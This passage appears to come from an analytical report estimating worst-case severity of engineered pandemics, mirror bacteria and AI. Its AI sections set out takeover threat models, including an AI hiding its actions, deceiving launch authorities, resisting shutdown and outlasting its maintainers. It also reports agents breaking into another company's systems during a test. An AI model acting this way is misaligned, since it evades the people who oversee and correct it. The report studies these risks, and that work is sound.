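The best-known estimate is in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He gives a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and 1 in 10,000 for a natural one. For natural disease, he argues from the fossil record that humanity and similar species have lasted too long for natural extinction risks to exceed 0.1% a century. He thinks most of the remaining danger comes from a permanent collapse of civilisation. He has no such record for engineered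 disease, so his estimate is a judgement based on laboratory escapes, the Soviet Union's huge weapons programme and the growing number of people who can use advanced biotechnology.

### The sceptics and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad has written a series of essays arguing that researchers exaggerate existential risks. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) reviews Ord's evidence on the risk from engineered pandemics and finds that none of it leads to a figure like 1 in 30. Laboratories do leak, for example, but Ord's conclusion from this is about pandemics on the scale of 1918 or worse. Nobody thinks a repeat of 1918 would end civilisation, so the argument depends entirely on the possibility of a worse pandemic.

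Thorstad is right that Ord leaves a gap here, about severity as much as likelihood. Anyone defending an existential outcome has to explain how a pandemic could go from killing 3% of humanity to killing nearly everyone. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection, treatment and other countermeasures. Evolution may also select against such a pathogen, because one that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread.

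They reply that some diseases already kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others infect more than 95% of a population. No known disease does both, but biotechnology might remove the natural trade-off between lethality and infectiousness. Lewis similarly argues that evolution favors pathogens that reproduce well, which are not necessarily the ones that harm people most. Natural diseases are therefore a poor guide to how harmful a disease could be.

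History supports both sides. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans. But peoples like the Abenaki faced several new diseases at once, while colonists were taking their land. Disease is recorded as causing the extinction of only one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. The death tolls of ancient pandemics are also in doubt. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that the Plague of Justinian killed 25 million people in the sixth century, over 10% of humanity, whereas Lewis prefers a figure of about 6 million, or 3%. He also cites a study of papyri, inscriptions and pollen that found little sign of a major disaster at the time.

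Thorstad adds that public health measures work, citing an estimate that simple ones, such as restrictions on travel and contact, had reduced COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. But few governments elsewhere matched that response, and COVID-19 eventually infected most of the world's people. A deadlier disease might frighten people into stricter precautions, but it could also kill or scare away the nurses, police and delivery drivers those precautions depend on.

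Past weapons programmes are another reason for doubt. Ord emphasises the size of the Soviet programme, which employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. Thorstad quotes a weapons specialist who concluded that, as far as outsiders can tell, the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. This is good evidence that biological weapons are hard to make and use, but weaker evidence about the worst case, because armies want weapons they can aim and control. An uncontrollable contagious disease would not meet that requirement, however many people it killed.

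In the comments on a copy of Thorstad's essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes also objects that the Soviet programme used the science of the 1980s, while Ord's estimate covers the whole coming century. Thorstad had said that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. Byrnes thinks this comparison is misleading, and that the right test is 10,000 different pandemics, some of them much deadlier. Vasco Grilo, who posted the copy, answers that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well, so the net effect of progress isn't obvious.

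Thorstad says most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. Another commenter traced this claim to a panel of four specialists and two papers with a total of seven authors, which is too few people to represent a field. Grilo pointed out that specialists in the forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, which is closer to Ord's figure than Thorstad's description suggests.

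Lewis shares several of the sceptics' doubts, but he puts the risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe this century at about 1% or more. His estimate covers a much milder event than Ord's 3.3% does. His threshold is the death of roughly 10% of humanity, and he thinks civilisation would have reasonable prospects of recovering even from a loss of 99%. He also excludes slow disasters such as antibiotic resistance. One attempt to model its worst case gave 100 million deaths over 35 years, which he regards as terrible but no threat to humanity's future.

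Part of the disagreement persists because one side will not publish its reasons in full. Thorstad complains that he has struggled to get members of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on extreme risks, to tell him exactly what the threat is. Lewis explains that they are reluctant because a detailed description of how a disease could kill billions might help somebody cause it. Their caution is sensible, but it prevents readers from checking the argument. A rater who relies on public evidence can defend an estimate of billions of deaths and perhaps a permanent collapse, but has no detailed account of how a disease alone could kill everyone.

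The next table gives low, central and high figures for an engineered pandemic, to set beside those for nuclear war and climate change.

| | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 million | The top of Gryphon Scientific's range for an influenza strain that escapes from a laboratory (modelled) |
| Central | 900 million | Clade X without a vaccine (invented scenario) |
| High | 3.3 billion | 80% infected, half of whom die (assumed) |

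The high figure has the least support. It is lower than the high figure for nuclear war only because of the shares chosen. Someone who thinks engineering could remove every natural trade-off might choose 95% for both shares and get 7.5 billion deaths. All three rows leave out famine and other indirect deaths.

### Whether AI raises the ceiling or widens access

AI could make biological attacks more common without making the worst one any worse. Suppose that each attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a billion people and cannot kill more. The chance that at least one attack kills a billion people is about 1% with ten attacks and 63% with a thousand. The risk is much higher with more attacks, but the ceiling, the most harm a single attack can do, is still a billion deaths.

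Jonas Sandbrink used this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) to separate two kinds of AI system. Language models, such as those behind chatbots, mainly widen access because they can explain existing knowledge to people without training. Biological design tools learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences and propose new molecules or organisms. Sandbrink thought these tools could raise the ceiling by helping skilled people design pathogens worse than any in nature.

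The two effects can also combine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could give many more people an easy way to kill millions, and could let experts do even greater damage. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him, but says that such warnings rest on limited evidence. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who studies biosecurity, told Scientific American that future AI agents might coach non-experts in biological design. Language models would then give more people access to whatever the design tools made possible.

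Most of the evidence so far concerns how many people could carry out an attack, which leaves open how bad the worst attack could be. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed studies of both kinds of system and found that the research was at an early stage, often speculative and sometimes unclear about its methods. It concluded that the models of that time posed no immediate risk. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Olvera interviewed specialists with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They said that biological weapons are very difficult to make and that near-term AI may not change this as much as people expect.

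A National Academies committee assessed the worst case more directly in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It found that AI tools could already design fairly simple things such as toxins. A toxin can kill people exposed to it, but it doesn't replicate, so it can't spread from person to person and start an epidemic. Pandemic-scale harm would require a self-replicating pathogen, and the committee found that no existing tool could design a new virus from scratch. It also thought there was too little data to train one to do so.

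Part of that assessment soon needed qualifying. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute in California released a preprint on viruses whose entire genomes an AI model had written, and *Science* published the study in August 2026. Zimmer (2026), in the New York Times, described the work as the first time scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. According to the preprint, 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. The team used a well-studied natural virus as its template and excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the model's training data.

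Commentators disagree about how much this changes. Semafor's *Scientists unveil new AI-made viruses* (2026) warns that people could use the same abilities to make deadly pathogens. InnovATEBIO's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence*, an article for biotechnology teachers, asks whether the method is just a faster version of what evolution already does. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that viral weapons could become much easier to produce and more harmful than those used in the past. Past attacks killed so few people, however, that a new weapon could be more harmful without killing many.

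The study shows that AI can write a complete, working genome for a small virus, but not that it can predict how contagious or deadly a new virus would be in people. Those two properties determine the death toll. They depend on the human immune system and on how people live, which are much harder to model than the growth of a virus in a dish of bacteria. Bloomfield urges great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex organisms, which is reasonable even though nobody has shown that this would work.

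The size of the human population also limits how far AI could raise the death toll. If an engineered pandemic could already kill 3.3 billion people without AI, AI could multiply that toll by only 2.5 before nobody was left. AI would make a bigger difference to severity if it prevented survivors from recovering from an otherwise recoverable disaster. It might also reduce severity, since the same design tools can help researchers develop vaccines and treatments faster.

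### Mirror life

The pandemic arithmetic does not work for mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins are almost all left-handed, while DNA and RNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who warned of the danger thought it would take at least a decade.

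In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a longer technical report. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells. The group argued that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and might therefore fail to detect mirror bacteria or respond too weakly. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep natural bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The researchers could not rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create such organisms unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe.

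If this is right, the share of people infected would not depend on R, the number of others each patient infects, because people could pick up mirror bacteria from soil, water or dust. The disease would keep returning even if R were zero, and isolating patients would do little good. An ordinary epidemic slows down as survivors become immune, but bacteria living in the environment would persist without human hosts, so anyone who avoided infection in the first year would face the same danger in the second.

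The harm would also extend beyond people. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, describes the fear that mirror bacteria could evade the defences of humans, animals and plants and spread faster than society could deploy countermeasures. A person who survived infection, or who took an effective antibiotic, could still starve if crops and livestock died. Multiplying the population by two shares therefore cannot give a death toll, and nobody has published a credible alternative calculation.

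Many scientists doubt parts of this account. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which one speaker, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing. Participants disagreed about how the immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors at all. Natural organisms have had billions of years to adapt to their surroundings, and a mirror bacterium would have to compete with them for food that mostly has the wrong handedness for it. Some participants also asked whether predators could still eat it.

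The workshop document records individual opinions and makes no collective finding. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that promotes discussion of the risks, requested the workshop, and eleven signatories of the *Science* article sit on its advisory committee. This connection doesn't invalidate the discussion, in which doubters had ample opportunity to speak. Two speakers, Philip Dawson and Romy Chakraborty, said that individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting medicines, offer large benefits and few risks. Speakers disagreed about how hard it would be to get from these molecules to a living mirror cell, and whether it was too early to choose precautions.

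*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the original warning, despite its name, concerns only bacteria that feed on organic matter. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, because a virus needs its host's cells to reproduce, and their machinery has the wrong handedness.

Mirror life meets the test for a worst plausible case because scientists have described a causal path to it and no known fact rules it out. But there is less evidence for this path than for the one from nuclear war to famine. Parts of the nuclear path have been observed, since cities have burned in firestorms and volcanic eruptions have cooled the climate, while no animal, crop or ecosystem has ever been exposed to a mirror bacterium. A rater can reasonably describe the worst outcome as the death of most people and lasting damage to nature, but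 any precise death toll would be a guess.

No one can safely test the last steps of the argument, because doing so would require releasing the organism. The earlier steps are easier to test. For example, workshop participants suggested exposing animals or laboratory-grown tissue to mirror molecules to see how the immune system reacts. A strong response would weaken the case for mass infection, but it would not show whether mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water.

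## Estimating the worst case for AI

Nobody has a way to calculate the worst-case harm from AI comparable to the methods used for nuclear war and pandemics. Analysts can use the tonnes of soot from a nuclear war to estimate how many people would have no food. They can estimate deaths in a pandemic by multiplying the population by the share infected and the share of those infected who die. The worst outcomes claimed for AI are supported mostly by argument, and they include a billion deaths, human extinction, and a permanent loss of human power that need not involve any deaths.

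### Why AI has no damage model

An AI system can't physically hurt anyone until it acts through something else, such as a weapon, a power grid or a person who follows its instructions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, calls AI an "enabling" technology whose risks come from how its capabilities interact with institutions and infrastructure. Analysts therefore need one model of the hazard that AI acts through and another of how AI changes that hazard. The same cyberattack might kill nobody or hundreds of people, depending on whether a city's hospitals have working generators.

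AI systems may also adapt to resistance. A system pursuing a goal could try another method when people block the first, so the final harm would depend on actions and responses that nobody can list in advance. By contrast, physics determines how fast soot leaves the stratosphere, whatever governments do, and a virus evolves but doesn't plan. The AI systems in the worst scenarios also don't exist yet, and forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do in five years. Modellers of nuclear war know roughly how many warheads there are and what each can do.

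Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, says that warnings about AI and extinction are mostly vague and rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat. Chin maps these steps for six kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. For weapons of mass destruction, the chain starts with a model that has dangerous knowledge, continues with the release of a harmful agent, and ends with "mass injury and loss of lives". The chains help people see where they could intervene, but they contain no quantities, so they can't be used to estimate a death toll.

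Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer something that looks more like a model. They define a gap between what AI systems can do in the world and what people can do to monitor and stop them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as shorthand. Even a widening gap would not prove that people were in danger, because existing safeguards might still be more than sufficient. There is also no way to convert the size of the gap into a number of deaths.

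Their rule about evidence is more useful to a rater. It requires separate evidence for each step by which an AI disaster could cause extinction. A system must first do real harm, and the harm must spread. People must then fail to stop it, and the survivors must fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Proof that an AI system can break into a computer network is evidence for the first step but almost none for the last.

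### Making other disasters worse

The best-known figure for the harm people could do with AI is a billion deaths. In September 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to drive events that would kill that many, though it would be "pretty hard to get to 100%". Scribner (2026) opens *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* by reporting that Gates can see a future where AI wipes out humanity, which is a stronger claim than the quotation supports. Business Today explains that Gates was describing the possible scale of misuse, not predicting it. According to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns Rogue Actors With AI Could Drive a Billion Deaths*, he separated the present danger from terrorists or hostile states with AI tools from the longer-term fear that AI systems could escape human control, though he thought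 people could still turn off the computer.

A billion people is about 12% of humanity, slightly more than the forecasters' threshold for a catastrophe. Gates gave no calculation, but his figure is close to the 900 million deaths projected in the Clade X exercise and the 926 million in the second-smallest modelled nuclear war. It is a believable toll for an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that someone used AI to start. The evidence for that toll comes from research on pandemics and nuclear war, and AI is one more possible cause of either.

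The worst case for war is the famine after a full-scale nuclear exchange, with 5.3 billion deaths in the largest model. AI could make such a war more likely even if nuclear arsenals did not grow. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards, according to *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times from September 2026. That could change if armed forces made AI models part of the decision to launch, or if AI systems gained unauthorised access.

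Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is also sceptical that AI could seize nuclear weapons. She told CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News, that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to arrive on a USB drive. This shows how hard such an attack is, but also that attackers can reach offline computers with a person's help. An AI system might not need access if it could deceive someone with the authority to launch.

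The high figure for pandemics is the 3.3 billion deaths assumed for an engineered pathogen. Cyberattacks are harder to rate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that it might be only months before a swarm of AI agents could seize control of the internet and do billions of dollars of damage. A $5 billion loss would rate level 4 on the five-level survey rubric but only level 2 on the six Harm Severity Levels. Amodei's warning covers attacks on power grids, water and transport, which could also kill people, but the Los Angeles Times gives no death toll, and some experts it cites find a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched. The death toll would depend heavily on how long repairs took, because hospitals can run on generators for days but a city can't go without clean water for months.

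Raters also risk counting the same deaths twice, as they do with a war that climate change helps to start. Suppose terrorists use AI and an engineered pathogen to kill 100 million people, but could have killed 1 million without AI. An estimate for engineered biology should include all 100 million deaths, while AI's contribution is 99 million. If the terrorists could not have attacked without AI, its contribution is also 100 million. A rater could reasonably use either the biology estimate or the AI estimate, as long as nobody adds them together.

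### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most direct attempt to determine whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Vermeer, a scientist, and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and excluded disasters that left survivors.

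The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that even an AI that could launch all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000, would probably not cause extinction. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Ordinary global warming would also leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But the team thought that the deliberate, large-scale release of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

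Disease was also a plausible extinction threat, although a very high death rate is not enough. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even so, his team thought an AI-assisted attack might come close to killing everyone. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too.

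RAND's team identified four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. He also writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. These statements are compatible because developers might give a system a dangerous objective by mistake, but the system would still have to work persistently to achieve it.

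The report's findings are more worrying on severity than on likelihood, though readers could easily find the report reassuring. Its team expected to find no path to extinction but could not rule out two of the three it examined. On likelihood today, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) fairly summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could cause great devastation if people gave it that aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

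The percentages are also less reassuring if the attacker can try again. A second disaster that killed 99.99% of 830,000 survivors would leave 83 people, too few by Vermeer's estimate for the species to recover. Survivors of the first disaster would probably live in remote places and distrust strangers, so the same method might work far less well the second time. But unlike a virus or a cloud of soot, an AI that was still operating could look for another method.

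### A slower route to the same end

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises awareness of such threats, built its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), around this point. It argues that Vermeer's team asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom take power by killing all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. By the Observatory's arithmetic, control required killing about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had taken lasting control could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan", so it would not need to kill everyone at once.

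The Dutch example is a weak basis for a numerical estimate. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had also died in the five days of fighting, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, whereas AI has no army. But the occupation still shows how much more harm a conqueror can do after taking control. The Nazis and their collaborators went on to murder about 100,000 Dutch Jews. Allied armies from outside ended the occupation, but if people everywhere lost control to AI systems, nobody would be left outside to rescue them.

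The Observatory adds that an AI could manipulate what people believe, or steal money and hire people to do whatever it could not do itself. It also objects that RAND's researchers had no reason to assume that a system much more intelligent than they are would use only the three methods they thought of. It concedes that all this is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it. One commenter on the post complained that it gave no concrete example of how an AI would kill everyone. Another accused it of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction.

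Both readers have a point, but the reply corrects an important assumption. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them, could come long before most of the deaths. A rater who looks only at the first month might record a few thousand deaths and miss why the outcome was so severe. But RAND's four requirements still apply, because even an AI with unlimited time would need to run its own power stations and factories before it could do without people.

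### The case for extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest claim, that building an AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. They argue that an AI's goals may differ from the ones its developers intended, because developers don't write those goals directly. Instead, developers train a very large network until its behaviour scores well, without fully understanding what it has learned. Almost any goal would be easier to achieve with more computers, energy and materials, and harder if somebody switched the system off. In their view, a system far more capable than humans could therefore take what it needed and prevent people from interfering. Unless it also cared about human survival, it would have no reason to keep the Earth habitable.

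Soares said in the CNN story that if escaped AIs didn't care about people and had any goal that more computers would help them achieve, they would by default turn the world into something people couldn't survive. He means this literally: "It really is about literally everyone on the planet dying." The argument doesn't require the AIs to hate people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the same idea in 2003 with an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and eventually turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories.

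Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation could help a system pursue some other goal. They point out that this depends on the system and the constraints on it, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires AI to become very capable before anyone can correct its goals. If progress were gradual, developers might catch the first failures while the systems were still weak.

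When asked how the killing would happen, Soares suggested that robots able to build factories, and then more robots, would be a kind of mechanical life form that no longer depended on people. At some point, humanity would "silently cross the point of no return". But he thinks the details matter little, because a system that had repeatedly improved itself would find methods that humans can't imagine. Similarly, a beginner playing against a chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves.

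The chess analogy supports the claim that people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the method, but it is much less helpful for judging whether an AI would win. Chess programs have beaten people in many games with fixed rules and equal pieces, whereas an AI would start with no factories, little reliable knowledge of many physical processes and several billion potential opponents. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in biology, objects that if intelligence were enough to make things work in a laboratory, drug design would be easy. He adds that information about chemical weapons has long been public, yet few people use them because governments control the supplies.

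Khlaaf objects on methodological grounds. She says that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong, and that without this requirement they become like religious arguments. If the answer to every obstacle is that a superintelligence would find a way round it, no evidence about nuclear security or laboratory work could count against the possibility of extinction.

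The objection is valid for the final step, because nobody can observe a superintelligence and nobody would survive extinction to confirm the prediction. But researchers can test earlier steps by checking whether training gives models goals that their developers didn't intend, whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them, and whether they interfere with attempts to switch them off. Consistently good results from increasingly capable models would weaken the argument that AI could cause extinction, while bad results would support the early steps without settling whether the final one is correct.

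A worst plausible case must have a causal path that someone can state, which rules out harms described only as "beyond human imagination". The slower path from lasting loss of control to automated industry and an Earth that people can't live on meets this definition, so extinction is defensible as the worst plausible case for AI. The evidence is thin, because this path is far less detailed than the one from burning cities to famine, and nobody has observed its later stages on any scale.

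### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as an independent opponent or "a separate species". They say that calling AI normal is "not to understate its impact", and compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and organisations learned to use them.

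Their case against extinction depends on the difference between intelligence and power. A system can do great damage only if it controls something important, and people decide what it controls. A company would not put an AI in charge of its factories before the AI had proved reliable at smaller jobs. The paper clip machine would fail at those smaller jobs because it has so little common sense.

This is a good reply to stories in which a single badly worded instruction ends the world. It is less convincing about a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, since such a system could pass every test. Competition may also push companies to give AI systems access before the systems have been shown to be reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need to prove that such failures are impossible, since they argue for making society resilient enough to limit the damage. In their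 view, the worst cases come from familiar sources, such as arms races, crime and governments that abuse their power. The worst possible harm would then be the worst that people could do with AI, which might still include a nuclear war.

### The public dispute of September 2026

The disagreement became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because the work was too dangerous. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Such warnings weren't new, but these came from employees of a leading AI company and concerned the next decade. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, hundreds of prominent people had signed a statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

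Readers got few answers about how AI would kill everyone. Coxon wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad paths, in which people use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. It also noted that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. Hubinger's figure was for extinction, while Amodei's often-quoted 10% to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome, a much wider category, so the two figures are not evidence that the men agree.

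Politicians and company heads mostly argued about whether to take the warnings seriously. *Trump Says Bill Gates Loves AI* (Leeman, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the fears as a Democratic hoax. Gates had told NBC they were "not a hoax at all". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called much of the talk of extinction "rhetoric that is filled with doom" and said companies had good commercial reasons to be careful. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, called the scenarios science fiction that helps AI companies recruit staff.

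Motives are poor evidence either way. An AI company might exaggerate the dangers to make its products seem powerful, or play them down to avoid regulation. Coxon's resignation shows that he was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. The dispute produced one relevant piece of evidence about current systems, which Axios took from the International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026. The report found that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Companies have since released more capable models, so the finding needs regular updating. It also covers only the systems that existed then, while the worst case concerns future ones.

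### Disempowerment without mass death

People could also survive but lose control of their future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three forms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future, which they could do while treating everybody well.

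*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any sudden advance or any AI system trying to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits could likewise ignore its citizens without losing much revenue.

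Competition would drive the change. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take. Voters could in theory demand protection, but companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

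Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of harm. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while their share of economic power falls towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many can't afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. The researchers think this could end in extinction without anyone deciding to kill people, because people would lose the resources they live on.

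AI could also make authoritarian rule last. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the most cruel past states depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and either group can refuse. If AI systems did these jobs, a small group could keep power without anyone else's cooperation. In the worst version, a world government of this kind never falls. It could cause enormous suffering and still kill fewer people than a single large war.

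Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but ignore feedback that would slow it. He expects people who fear for their jobs or rights to organise and vote, and some governments to choose a different course. Societies have often restricted or redirected new technology, so he thinks people are unlikely to lose power smoothly.

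Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect economic pressure to overcome it. Jedlička is right that they need more evidence for that prediction. His objection lowers the chance of a quiet decline more than it lowers the severity of the worst outcome. He also expects major social conflict, which could kill people. A movement against AI might restore human control, or it might fail and give a government an excuse for permanent emergency powers.

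Direct evidence is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies what it calls situational disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, and treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent, structural and pervasive form. It suggests that the two are linked. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well, more and more important work could drift away from what people want. But a person who relies too much on a chatbot can stop using it, whereas the worst case requires that humanity as a whole can't stop relying on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that handing decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people can realistically take them back.

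Severity scales differ most on outcomes like these. The table shows how four AI outcomes rate on three scales: the survey rubric, the Harm Severity Levels (HSLs) and the actuaries' Planetary Solvency scale.

| Outcome | Deaths | Survey rubric | HSL | Planetary Solvency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet takeover costing $5 billion | Not estimated | 4 of 5 | 2 of 6 | Below the top three bands |
| Misuse that kills a billion people | 1 billion | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | Decimation |
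| Permanent disempowerment in a growing economy | Possibly none | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | Below the top three bands |
| Human extinction | 8.3 billion | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | Extreme |

The actuaries count deaths and lost output, so they would rate permanent disempowerment no higher than the internet takeover if the economy kept growing. The other two scales give it the same rating as extinction. A rater who thinks it belongs between the takeover and extinction has to explain that in words, including how much of the loss comes from suffering, lost freedom or lost possibilities for future generations.

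### What small incidents can show

The AI incidents that alarmed people in 2026 were small by these standards. OpenAI later reported, for example, that in July its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, with no reported deaths or injuries. That incident rates level 1 for physical harm on the survey rubric, and it reaches the lowest Harm Severity Level only if it caused at least $10 million in losses.

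Such incidents are good evidence about the early steps of a causal path. They can show that an AI system did more than people authorised, how long people took to notice and whether they managed to stop it. If a safeguard fails repeatedly in harmless cases, nobody should rely on it in a dangerous one. A record of prompt, successful shutdowns would be somewhat reassuring.

A record of small harms is much weaker evidence about the largest one. Suppose that a database contains 1,000 AI incidents, none of which killed a million people. If each incident had the same independent chance, p, of being that deadly, the chance of seeing none would be:

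(1 − p)^1,000

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. So, at the usual 95% confidence level, the record is compatible with up to 3 in every 1,000 incidents killing a million people or more. It also gives no information about whether the deadliest of those incidents would kill 1 million people or 8 billion.

Even that calculation assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. An AI system that can't run a factory without people provides little evidence about one that can. A short record can be misleading for biological weapons too. The deadliest attack on Gryphon Scientific's list killed five people, but pandemic researchers would put the worst case far higher.

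## What expert surveys say about the size of the worst outcomes

Expert surveys about global threats usually cover how likely a disaster is, not how bad it would be. But some include questions about two sizes of disaster from the same cause, and comparing the answers shows how severe the experts expect such a disaster to be. By this measure, most groups of respondents think a catastrophe caused by AI is much more likely to end in human extinction than one caused by nuclear war. The groups disagree widely about how much more likely, and about how engineered pathogens compare with the other two.

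### How to get severity from two probabilities

Extinction is also a catastrophe, whatever the threshold, so the probability of a catastrophe includes the probability of extinction. Dividing the smaller figure by the larger, as with Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates, gives the share of catastrophes that a respondent expects to end in extinction:

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe)

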